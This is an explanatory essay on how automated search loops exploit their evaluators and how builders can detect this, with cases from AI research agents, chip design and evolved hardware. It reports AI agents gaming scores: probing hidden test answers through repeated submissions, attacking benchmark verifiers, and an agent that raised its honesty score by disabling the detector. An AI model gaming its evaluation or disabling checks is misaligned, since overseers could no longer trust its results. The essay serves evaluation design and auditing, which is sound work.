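Hidden answers can also leak through the scores. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an Anthropic project in which nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed. For example, if the weak model scores 60 percent and the strong model would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a method that reaches 65 percent closes a quarter of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and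 closed 0.23 of the gap. The agents closed 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents never saw the test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a score each time. To find out a hidden answer, they changed one prediction, resubmitted and checked whether the score rose. They also trained many copies of a model from different random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. On a coding dataset, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made both models' judgments unnecessary. The researchers had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

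The project also shows that a holdout can share the flaws of the data used in the search. On a math dataset, the agents discovered that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding dataset, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually correct. These shortcuts also worked on the harder held-out questions, presumably because the researchers had built both sets the same way. A good holdout therefore needs to come from a different source or process.

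Wen and colleagues ran their main search on a dataset of chat preferences, which was harder to exploit, and then tried two of the resulting methods on math and coding. The best one worked on both, and the other only on math. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. At least one method was a real advance, since it also worked on math and coding, but the 0.97 probably overstates it because the agents had used the test set to choose among their ideas.

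### Testing the evaluator before the search

Finding a flaw before a long search takes far less computing than finding it afterward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built checks before the search into AlphaEvolve's interface, which 11 mathematicians used for more than 2,300 experiments. Earlier users had seen programs raise their scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring function mishandled. In the new interface, an assistant drafts the scoring function, and the user runs it on a starting program and inspects the result, often as a picture. A separate agent checks the setup for known kinds of reward hacking, but it cannot recognize new kinds, and some flaws appear only during a long search.

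A short trial search can reveal some gains that exist only in the score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's defenses. Their scoring function counted a missing reply as a success, so AlphaEvolve produced prompts long enough to crash the servers. They recommend starting with a small run, checking measures that are not part of the score, and finding out why those measures lag behind the score before starting a larger run.

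A more thorough approach is to have one agent attack the evaluator while another repairs it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often such attacks succeed. They told three leading models to look for shortcuts on 1,968 command-line tasks, and the models got past the verifier on 323 (16 percent).

One repair loop for verifiers uses three agents. The "hacker" reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task. The "fixer" changes the verifier to block the exploit, and the "solver" attempts the task honestly to confirm that a real solution still passes. The loop then repeats with the changed verifier. On KernelBench, the score is the original program's running time divided by the new program's. One attack slowed the original program, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

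The researchers then tested the repaired verifiers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one used in the loop.

| Share of attempts that passed | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, the model's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, the model's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
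| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench's verifier may still be insecure despite the zeros. The researchers collected the attacks once and ran the same programs against each version of the verifier, so the hacker could not adapt to the repairs. Inside the loop, where the hacker could adapt, as a proposer in a long search can, it was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended.

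On KernelBench, the rate for honest solutions was unchanged only after the researchers had the fixer relax two of its rules. Before that, the final verifier rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with one fixed solution. That solution did not use the standard method for loading custom GPU code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking the method. A solver that writes a new solution each time would probably have exposed the problem.

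Terminal Bench did use such a solver, but the repairs still made the verifier reject more honest work. They cut the success rate of the model's own attacks by a factor of 2.3 and that of honest solutions by only 1.2, so a larger share of passing solutions should now be genuine. Some tasks can't be repaired. For example, one requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

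### Measuring what the score leaves out

A real gain can come with defects that the score does not measure. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed every test in the suite its developers had relied on, a well-known set of more than 900 C programs. It also passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Most of the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The compiler accepted more than 40 of the 61 invalid programs. Nobody had cheated, but the original suite checked only whether valid programs ran correctly, so accepting invalid ones had never lowered the score.

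Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini shows the same effect within a search. They used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs, and its score did not include performance on jailbreaks. The table compares the starting design with two that the search produced.

| Probe design | Overall test error | Existing jailbreaks missed |
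|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| From early in the search | 2.9% | 42.3% |
| From the end of the search | 2.5% | 11.3% |

The overall error fell at each step, so it did not reveal that both new designs missed many more jailbreaks than the original. The final design was much better in other respects. For example, it missed 5 percent of attacks hidden in very long texts, compared with 88 percent for the original.

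The test results also improved less than the search score did. The researchers attribute this to noise, since some random seeds happened to suit their measure, and they reduced it by training each design with several seeds. A gap between the search score and a holdout score can come from luck, reward hacking or a difference between the two sets of data. Repeating the original measurement helps to separate luck from the other two causes, because only a gain from luck should shrink.

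A builder can follow this example by choosing a few extra measures before the search starts and recording them for every new incumbent. The builder should keep these measures out of the prompt and the score. Like any holdout, they lose their value if the builder uses them to reject programs.

### Auditing someone else's result

Suppose a team announces that its search loop has made a GPU kernel twice as fast. The audit below requires the original program, the final program and the harness, and it starts with the steps that take the least work.

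1. **Check whether the result is possible.** If the kernel has to read 4 gigabytes from memory that supplies 2,000 gigabytes per second, it cannot finish in less than 2 milliseconds. A shorter time means that the kernel skips work or that the timer is wrong.
2. **Predict the effect in real use.** If the operation takes 20 percent of training time, doubling its speed should make training about 11 percent faster.
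3. **Ask for the full log.** It should include the number of proposals, how often the agent received a score on the test data, and any exploits that people removed by hand. A search with thousands of scored submissions has in effect used its test set for selection.
4. **Repeat the original measurement.** Run both programs several times in a clean copy of the harness. If the gain shrinks, at least part of it was luck. If it stays the same, it may still be an exploit.
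5. **Measure the gain in a different way.** Write a new evaluator without reusing the old scoring code, give it new inputs and run the timer in a separate process. Then train a model with each kernel. A gain close to 11 percent supports the claim. A gain of zero, give or take 1 percent, means that the improvement exists only in the score.
6. **Undo the largest improvements.** Find the changes that raised the score most, read their code and remove them one at a time. Exploits often cause sudden jumps, although real discoveries can too.
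7. **Try to cheat the harness.** Submit a kernel that returns stored answers, one that does nothing and one that slows down the original program. If any of them passes, other results from the same harness need checking as well.
8. **Measure what the score omitted.** For a kernel, this includes memory use, numerical accuracy, other input sizes and whether a model can still learn when it uses the kernel.

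An auditor with time for only one of these steps should choose the fifth, because a new evaluator can expose gains that come from luck or exploits without anyone having to guess how the exploits work.

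## Checking the harness against the physical world: lessons from hardware design

A program runs on the same kind of computer that scores it, but a chip or an antenna has to work after someone builds it. Engineers can score a design by simulating how it should behave or by building it and measuring it. A simulator includes only the effects its developers modeled, and a search tends to keep designs that benefit from the simulator's errors. Repeating the simulation doesn't help, because it gives the same wrong answer each time. A physical test includes every effect, but some are specific to one chip, room or test bench, and a design can come to depend on them.

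### Circuits that depended on their surroundings

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit directly on an FPGA. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high output for one and a steady low output for the other. It could use 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells and had no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the cells had no obvious way to measure it.

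Each proposal was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the cells. The harness loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier experiments had checked only whether the output counted as a logical high or low, and they failed because small improvements did not raise the score. Thompson also calibrated the score so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output got zero. Without this correction, such useless circuits scored slightly above zero and the search got stuck on them.

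After 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly, as seen on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson set cells to constant outputs one at a time and left them that way if the circuit's behavior did not change. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. Thompson suggested that they influenced neighboring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which a logic-gate simulator would leave out.

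The circuit worked throughout the temperature range of the search, within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

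A later search produced a radio by accident. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz it was

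score = a + k × (f<sub>min</sub> ÷ f<sub>max</sub>) × (f<sub>target</sub> − |f<sub>target</sub> − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 readings, f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest readings, and k is a constant. The readings covered only 2 milliseconds.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The scoring excluded frequencies up to 60 Hz to remove hum from the 50 Hz British mains, but the test design didn't account for signals from the computers.

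Even some of the real oscillators depended on their laboratory surroundings. One kind stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, though it worked again after the researchers reloaded it. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30 percent. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on the measuring oscilloscope for an electrical connection to ground, and they failed without it.

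A longer measurement would probably have exposed the radio, because its frequency fluctuated, but not the weakness of Thompson's circuit, which worked reliably as long as it stayed on the same part of the same chip at a similar temperature.

### Varying the conditions that must not matter

Thompson proposed solving this problem by testing every circuit on about ten chips of the same model from separate batches. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary. A circuit would earn a high score only if it worked under all these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

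Thompson went on to create such a test environment, which he called the Evolvatron, according to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021). In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell repeated the search for a tone-detecting circuit under varied conditions and supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuit could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulator reproduced its behavior exactly, so it no longer relied on effects peculiar to one chip. The clock probably helped, since it gave the circuit a reliable way to measure time.

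Modern chips of the same model still differ. Whitley and colleagues loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four FPGAs at room temperature and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of almost 6 percent. In Bonetto's processor project, each change that was kept raised the score by 6.7 percent on average. If a harness ran the current design on one board and a proposed design on another, a difference between the boards could look like a gain of about that size. The harness should therefore run both designs on every board it uses.

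Someone building a harness can apply Thompson's approach in four steps:

1. List everything that could change without changing what the design is for. For a circuit, this includes the chip, the position on the chip, the temperature, the voltage and any attached instruments. For a program, it includes the machine, the random seed and the order of the tests.
2. Vary these conditions during the search. If testing every combination takes too long, choose some at random for each measurement. Thompson shuffled the ten bursts of sound every time, which kept circuits from succeeding by following a fixed sequence.
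3. Decide how to combine the results. A design that scores 1.0 on nine chips and 0 on the tenth has an average of 0.90, which beats a design that scores 0.88 on all ten. If the design has to work on every chip, the harness should use the lowest score instead.
4. Save some conditions for the final test, such as a chip from a batch that played no part in the search.

Making a circuit robust can require more silicon. Thompson's first circuit probably used less than a human designer would have needed, because it exploited details that conventional design rules forbid using. Someone who needs a circuit to work on only one chip at a steady temperature might reasonably prefer the smaller circuit.

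### Designs scored in a simulator

Searching in a simulator works well when the simulator captures the physics that matters. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes an antenna evolved for a mission of three small satellites. The project ran two evolutionary algorithms that represented antennas differently, then built the best design from each. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both antennas outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand in tests.

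This success is consistent with the oscillator experiments, where a simulated circuit failed to oscillate even with the expected stray capacitance included. An antenna of bent wire has few hidden parts, and well-established equations describe its behavior. Layzell's circuits also depended on electronic switches whose inner workings the researchers could not probe, so they did not know everything a simulator would have to include.

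The finished antennas still proved unsuitable because a change to the satellites' orbit changed the antenna's requirements. Building and measuring them could not have prevented this, since the search and the test both used the original requirements. Lohn, Hornby and Linden explain in *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* that the team mainly had to adjust the scoring functions. Within a month it had evolved, built and tested two new antennas, one of which went into space on the satellites in March 2006.

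Evolved transistor circuits took longer to reach that stage. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (2004), observed that such circuits normally failed outside the exact model and conditions of the search. Some of their examples are logic gates that passed every test in the search but lacked a quality that human designers take for granted:

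- An OR gate gave the right answers when its inputs changed in the order used by the test, but it responded very slowly to some other changes. Covering all the relevant changes took seven input steps instead of four.
- A NAND gate worked when its inputs changed within microseconds but gave wrong answers when they changed over seconds.
- An AND gate worked with a fixed electrical load, but its output weakened when it had to drive a copy of itself.

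Even a perfect simulator or a real chip would not have revealed these faults under the harness's inputs and loads, so the researchers had to add the missing tests.

They also proposed mixtrinsic evolution, which combines simulation with hardware. The harness randomly sends each design to the simulator or to a real chip, and over many generations it eliminates designs that do poorly in either. A design that exploits an error in the simulator will usually fail on the chip, while one that depends on a peculiarity of the chip will fail in the simulator. The method also rejects designs that use a real and reliable effect that the simulator omits.

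Stoica and colleagues designed a gate that switches between two logical functions when its supply voltage changes, running the whole search on a simplified transistor model. Before having the final design manufactured, they checked it with the manufacturer's complete model, at supply voltages up to 10 percent above and below normal and at temperatures of −20 and 200 °C. The finished gate behaved much as it had in simulation. They warn that the simplified model would be inadequate for circuits near the limits of performance, such as those that run at very high frequencies.

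### From a written specification to a chip layout

AI agents now carry out most of this process. In March 2026 the company Verkor published a processor that its agent had designed in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the agent wrote the circuit description and tests for each part, compared complete program runs with a reference simulator, and used timing reports to revise the design. The resulting layout had an estimated clock frequency of 1.48 GHz.

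That frequency is a prediction from ASAP7, a research model of a 7-nanometer manufacturing process that does not match any factory's production line. The processor scored 3,261 on CoreMark, or 2.20 per megahertz, while Bonetto's textbook processor started at 2.23 per megahertz. The comparison is rough because the compilers and memory differ, but it suggests that the design's speed came mostly from its high clock frequency.

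The specification required an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without this limit, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches and at passing results from one instruction to the next. The specification already included the goal of maximizing the CoreMark score, which such delays would lower, but that was evidently not enough. With the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and checked each version against it. If the average rose to 2 cycles, a processor running at 1.48 GHz would complete 740 million instructions per second instead of 987 million at 1.5 cycles, but the timing report would look the same. The paper does not report how often the weaker designs appeared.

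Accurate measurements also corrected the agent's mistaken ideas. It once reasoned that reducing the number of dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the circuit. Circuit descriptions don't work that way, and the agent's mistake showed up in the timing reports. The agent also had to choose between a faster way of handling branches and one that put less logic on the slowest path. It took versions of both to a full layout and found that the faster one could still meet the clock target.

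Such a layout no longer requires a private system. Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, used a publicly available Claude Sonnet model to reach 1.55 GHz with the same research kit. Four runs, two of which produced processors for an older manufacturing process, took 2 hours 34 minutes and cost $9.80 in tokens. The harness ran 40 standard test programs at three levels. The last level simulated the individual logic gates after routing, which can catch errors introduced when software turns the circuit description into gates.

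Larger designs are harder to check than to produce. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a version of the agent that develops its own specifications from a short request. In 80 hours it designed an accelerator that compresses a language model's KV cache and performs attention calculations on it. Because it had few simulation servers, the agent could test the complete model only on a text of 64 tokens. Krishna and colleagues suggest that special hardware or a server farm would allow texts of about 32,000 tokens. The 64-token test could have missed a fault that appears only in long texts.

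None of these three papers reports measurements from a manufactured chip.

### Arranging checks from rough to accurate

Chip designers normally start with quick, incomplete checks, then run slower, more complete ones on the designs that pass. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* gives enough detail to compare most of the stages. Its agents designed a processor that can start up to three instructions per cycle, and its harness, unlike Bonetto's, ran selected designs on a physical board. The table uses the paper's timings for CoreMark. The first figure is scaled down from the full simulation, and the last is Krishna and colleagues' estimate for a leading manufacturing process.

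| Check | What it can measure | What it can miss | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short simulation, 10 iterations | Results and clock cycles | Slow changes during a long run | About 20 seconds |
| Full simulation, 8,000 iterations | The same over a long run | The achievable clock frequency | 3.9 hours |
| Place-and-route | Size and estimated clock frequency | Errors in the timing model | About 24 minutes |
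| Run on an FPGA board | A long run on real hardware | Differences between boards or temperatures | 27.5 seconds more |
| Manufactured chip | The final product | Conditions the tests leave out | Over $30 million for the masks |

A more realistic check can also be faster. Building this design for the FPGA and running it there took about a tenth as long as simulating the full benchmark. If the final product is a custom chip, however, the FPGA can confirm the chip's logic but not its clock frequency or power consumption.

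The longer run was necessary to catch one harmful change to the processor. A new predictor reduced the cycle count in a 10-iteration test but increased it by 9.98 percent over 8,000 iterations. The agent rejected the change after two runs on the board. More than three hours later, a full simulation gave the same cycle count as the board, so the simulator was accurate and the short test had ended too early to show the slowdown.

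The modified processor used 2.62 percent fewer cycles until iteration 237, then became about 10 percent slower and stayed that way. Another part of the processor, which predicts when a load from memory should wait for earlier writes, had stored an entry that made a load wait every time. The waiting prevented the errors that would have caused the processor to correct the entry. By these figures, any test shorter than about 300 iterations would have shown a net gain, and averaging many such tests would only have made that misleading result look more certain.

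The order of the checks affects how much time a loop needs. Suppose two checks take times c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>, and independently reject shares r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> of proposals. Running check 1 before check 2 saves time on average if

c<sub>1</sub> ÷ r<sub>1</sub> < c<sub>2</sub> ÷ r<sub>2</sub>

For example, if a one-minute simulation rejects half of all proposals and a 24-minute place-and-route run rejects a fifth, their ratios of run time to rejection rate are 2 and 120. Running the simulation first takes an average of 13 minutes per proposal, compared with almost 25 in the opposite order. A fast check that rejects almost nothing may belong later in the sequence or not be worth running.

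### The dispute over Google's chip placement

A rough check is useful only if it predicts the more accurate one, and chip researchers have argued about this for years. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in the journal Nature. Their system, later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning to position the large blocks of a chip. Complete layout tools take too long to score every placement during training, so the system learns from a proxy cost:

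proxy cost = estimated wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

The weights λ and γ set the importance of crowded wiring and crowded components. The formula omits timing and power, which matter in the finished chip. Shorter wires and less congestion usually improve both, but the slowest path determines the clock frequency, and a placement can lengthen that path while shortening most wires.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), a group at the University of California San Diego that included Andrew Kahng examined Google's public code and found that the proxy cost correlated poorly with the final results for a test design. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the data showed a weak positive correlation between the proxy cost and every final measure except the area of the small standard components. They also objected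 that the analysis covered only one design in an older 45-nanometer technology, and only placements with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of the San Diego group's own results.

The objection about the range is statistically sound, because a correlation usually looks weaker when the data cover only part of the range. But a successful search ends up among placements with low proxy costs, so the correlation there determines whether lowering the proxy cost further still improves the chip. A proxy could work well for rejecting terrible placements and be nearly useless for choosing among good ones. Results from one older design cannot establish how well the proxy works on Google's own chips.

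The rest of the dispute concerns whether the comparison was fair. Google's researchers said the San Diego group had not trained the system on other chips first and had used much less computing power than the original work. Critics said outsiders could not reproduce the original results because Google had not released the chip designs behind them. Nature published an addendum with further details of the method in September 2024, and both sides were still publishing rebuttals that November. Google says it has used the system for several generations of its AI chips, which is evidence of practical value but does not show how much of the benefit comes from the proxy cost or how the system compares with the best alternatives. A fair test would give each method the same designs and computing time, then compare the timing and power of the finished layouts.

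### Choosing which proposals get the slower test

A fast score that correlates only weakly with true quality can still be useful for deciding what to test next. Suppose a loop has 1,000 proposals but can run an accurate, slow test on only 20 of them. The table shows the expected true quality of the proposal it chooses, in standard deviations above the average proposal, for two correlations between the fast score and true quality. It assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the slow test makes no errors.

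| How the loop chooses | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fast score, with no slow test | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow test on 20 random proposals | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Slow test on the 20 highest fast scores | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The best of the 1,000 proposals would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.2, the fast score is a poor way to pick the winner, but using it to choose the 20 finalists is still better than choosing them at random. Both sides of the placement dispute can therefore be partly right, because a proxy can be good enough to help a search but too weak to support claims about the finished chip.

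The correlation may also fall as the search finds more designs that exploit the fast score's errors. A harness can detect this by recording both scores whenever it runs the slow test. If designs keep doing worse than predicted, the builder should improve the fast score or send more proposals to the slow test. One or two of the 20 places should go to randomly chosen proposals with lower fast scores, because the slow test would otherwise miss good designs that the fast score underrates.

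A proposal needs the slow test, whatever its rank, if it is about to become the incumbent, because later changes will build on it. It also needs the test if it lies outside the range where anyone has compared the fast score with reality. In Bonetto's project, the second condition would have meant testing any design above the suspected 175 MHz limit on a board before accepting it.

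## Finding why a loop has stalled and replacing its evaluator

A loop that has rejected hundreds of proposals in a row may have found the best possible design. It may also have stalled because the proposer can't produce better designs, because the score no longer separates a good design from a better one, or because the gate rejects real improvements. The progress chart is flat in all of these cases, but the remedies differ, so a builder who guesses wrong may pay for a stronger model when the loop needs a harder benchmark.

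### A test for each cause

The gate is the easiest to test, because the log already contains the proposals it rejected. A builder can take the 20 rejected proposals with the highest scores and run each of them, and the incumbent, eight more times. If a single run has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two eight-run averages has a standard deviation of 0.5s. If none of the 20 is really better than the incumbent, the chance that any of them beats it by more than 1.4s is about 5 percent. If several do, either the threshold is too strict or the incumbent's recorded score is still inflated by an early lucky run. It is also worth having a person check a few proposals that failed the correctness gate, in case they were correct.

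To test the score, the builder needs two designs that independent evidence has already ranked, such as the current design and a copy with a user-confirmed improvement removed. If both get about the same score, the harness will not detect further improvements of that size either. Noise is one possible reason, and a score that has reached its ceiling is another. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a search in which one agent wrote research papers and a reviewer agent that never changed decided whether to accept them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so a better paper could not score higher.

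To test whether a loop has stalled because it ran out of ideas, the builder can change the model and keep the harness fixed. In *HWE Bench*, the weaker models stopped well short of the results that stronger models achieved on the same harness. Changing the search procedure can also help. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025) varied the search strategy and the ways of editing a solution on a fixed set of machine-learning competitions, and the best combination raised the rate of medal-winning results from 39.6 to 47.7 percent. The builder should confirm any gain from these changes on a holdout, because a stronger model may only be better at exploiting the harness.

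A chart may also be flat by chance, because real improvements become rarer as a search goes on. If one proposal in 200 is a real improvement and the gate keeps 90 percent of those, the gate will keep no real improvements in about 41 percent of 200-proposal stretches.

### Agents that survive by their benchmark scores

A stall is harder to trace in a self-editing agent, which is both the proposer and the object under test. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe an agent called SICA that edits its own scaffold. In each round, the version with the best score so far reads the results of all earlier versions, chooses an improvement to its own code and implements it. The harness then runs the new version on benchmark tasks. If a is its accuracy (from 0 to 1), c its cost per task in dollars and t its time per task in seconds, its score is

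score = 0.5a + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, t/300))

and a timeout halves it. With these weights, saving $2 or 60 seconds per task counts for as much as raising accuracy by 10 percentage points. A version that solves fewer tasks can therefore win by being faster.

Accuracy on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, rose from 17 to 53 percent over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. It fell from 44 to 27 percent in one round and reached 53 percent in the next. A score on 50 tasks can have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so luck probably explains part of these swings, but it cannot explain the whole gain of 36 points.

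SICA barely improved on math and science questions. Its main agent mostly passed them to a reasoning model, o3-mini, which scored 87 and 79 percent on the two benchmarks by itself. The complete agent averaged only 76 percent. Editing the scaffold could add little because the model already did most of the reasoning, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some additions interrupted that reasoning.

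*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule for which versions survive. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version replaces the proof with benchmark tests. It keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent. The loop is more likely to pick agents with higher scores or fewer descendants as parents. To save computing, it first tests each agent on 10 tasks, and only those that do well go on to larger sets.

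In 80 rounds, performance rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark, which consists of programming exercises in several languages. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the final agent scored 38 percent, which would have made the gain 24 points instead of 16.5. Some of the improvement also carried over between benchmarks, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which its search had not used.

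Two simpler versions of the system stalled. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the loop kept only the latest version, and one bad edit made later improvements harder to reach. Twice in the final agent's lineage, an agent scored lower than its parent, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage.

In another of the experiments, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 percent on SWE-bench with the original scaffold, no better than the older model used in the search. With the evolved scaffold, it scored 59.5 percent. Someone who had tried the new model only on the original scaffold might have concluded that changing the model made no difference, when the scaffold was limiting its score.

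In a side experiment on false statements, one version of the agent raised its honesty score by disabling the means of detecting them.

The design assumes that an agent with a better benchmark score is also better at improving itself. A later paper, "Huxley-Gödel Machine", reports that an agent's own score poorly predicts how its descendants will do. Its system therefore chooses each parent by the pooled success rate of all its descendants.

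### Replacing the evaluator during the search

The Red Queen Gödel Machine builds on that search method but lets the evaluator improve as well. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep evolving just to keep up with one another. AIDE² also improves agents, but against a fixed hidden score. Each entry in the Red Queen archive contains agents that do a task, evaluators that judge their work, and an agent that edits all of them. The code that runs the search and records the results stays fixed. A run proceeds as follows:

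1. The harness freezes one evaluator for a period called an epoch. That evaluator judges all the work in the epoch, so the scores are comparable.
2. The search meanwhile produces rival evaluators. The harness tests these challengers on ground truth, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with real accept or reject decisions. An evaluator can't win by giving generous scores to the task agents.
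3. At the end of the epoch, the harness compares the evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. For r right verdicts and w wrong ones, it takes the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + r, 1 + w) distribution. A challenger with 9 right out of 10 gets about 64 percent, while an incumbent with 80 out of 100 gets about 73 percent and keeps its place.
4. If a challenger wins, the harness erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Results from other sources, such as software tests, remain. The new evaluator judges an old agent's stored work only if the search returns to that agent.
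5. Each epoch is twice as long as the one before. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the harness then has to repeat at most about 25,000 judgments. If it replaced the evaluator after every evaluation, it might have to repeat 75 million.

Erasing the old evaluator's scores matters because they would otherwise continue to guide the search. In a control run that kept the scores, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents, and eventually the replacements stopped.

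The rule in step 3 is weaker than the one Iacob and colleagues describe in a blog post about the system, where they write that a challenger wins only when they are fairly sure it is statistically better. If both evaluators have judged the same 100 examples, a challenger with 81 right verdicts beats an incumbent with 80, a difference that luck could easily produce. The rule mainly protects against challengers tested on few examples. The long epochs also limit lucky wins, since a run of that length has only 14 points at which a challenger could win.

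The Red Queen system can also correct a bias in its evaluator. Language models that review papers tend to rate those written by language models more favorably. The reviewer from a search with a fixed evaluator accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. When Red Queen replaces a reviewer, it collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted and gives new reviewers credit for rejecting them. The reviewer it found this way accepted 32 percent of human papers and about 30 percent of AI-written ones.

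That reviewer is more even-handed but too strict, since half of the human papers had actually been accepted. Its accuracy on the human papers was 80 percent, compared with 88 percent for the lenient reviewer. The extra credit also rewards rejecting any AI-written paper that an earlier reviewer judged favorably, including a good one.

### Results of changing the evaluator

The table compares the best agents from the Red Queen system with those from a similar search whose evaluation stays fixed. On the two coding benchmarks, both searches use software tests, and the Red Queen system adds a reviewer that reads the code. DeepSWE consists of long software-engineering tasks. For papers and proofs, panels of models judge the final work.

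| Measure | Fixed evaluation | Red Queen system | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% | – |
| Polyglot tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% | – |
| Papers accepted by four reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% | – |
| Average proof score (out of 7) | 3.73 | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| Proofs with full credit | 45.0% | 48.3% | 55.0% |

The coding results are weaker than they look. DeepSWE's held-out set has only 28 tasks, so 82.1 and 75.0 percent correspond to 23 and 21 solved tasks. On Polyglot the difference is 3 tasks out of 166, although the Red Queen search used 26 to 42 percent fewer tokens to reach its result. The better evidence on DeepSWE is that the fixed search stopped improving, finding no better coder in a full run of 2.5 billion tokens, more than four times what the Red Queen search used before producing its winner. However, each method had only one run.

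The paper-writing result is large even without the system's own reviewer on the panel, with the acceptance rate rising from 26 to 44 percent. But the reviewers disagreed so much that the rate is weak evidence of quality. One accepted 86 percent of the best writer's papers, and another accepted 5 percent of the same papers. No human expert judged the papers.

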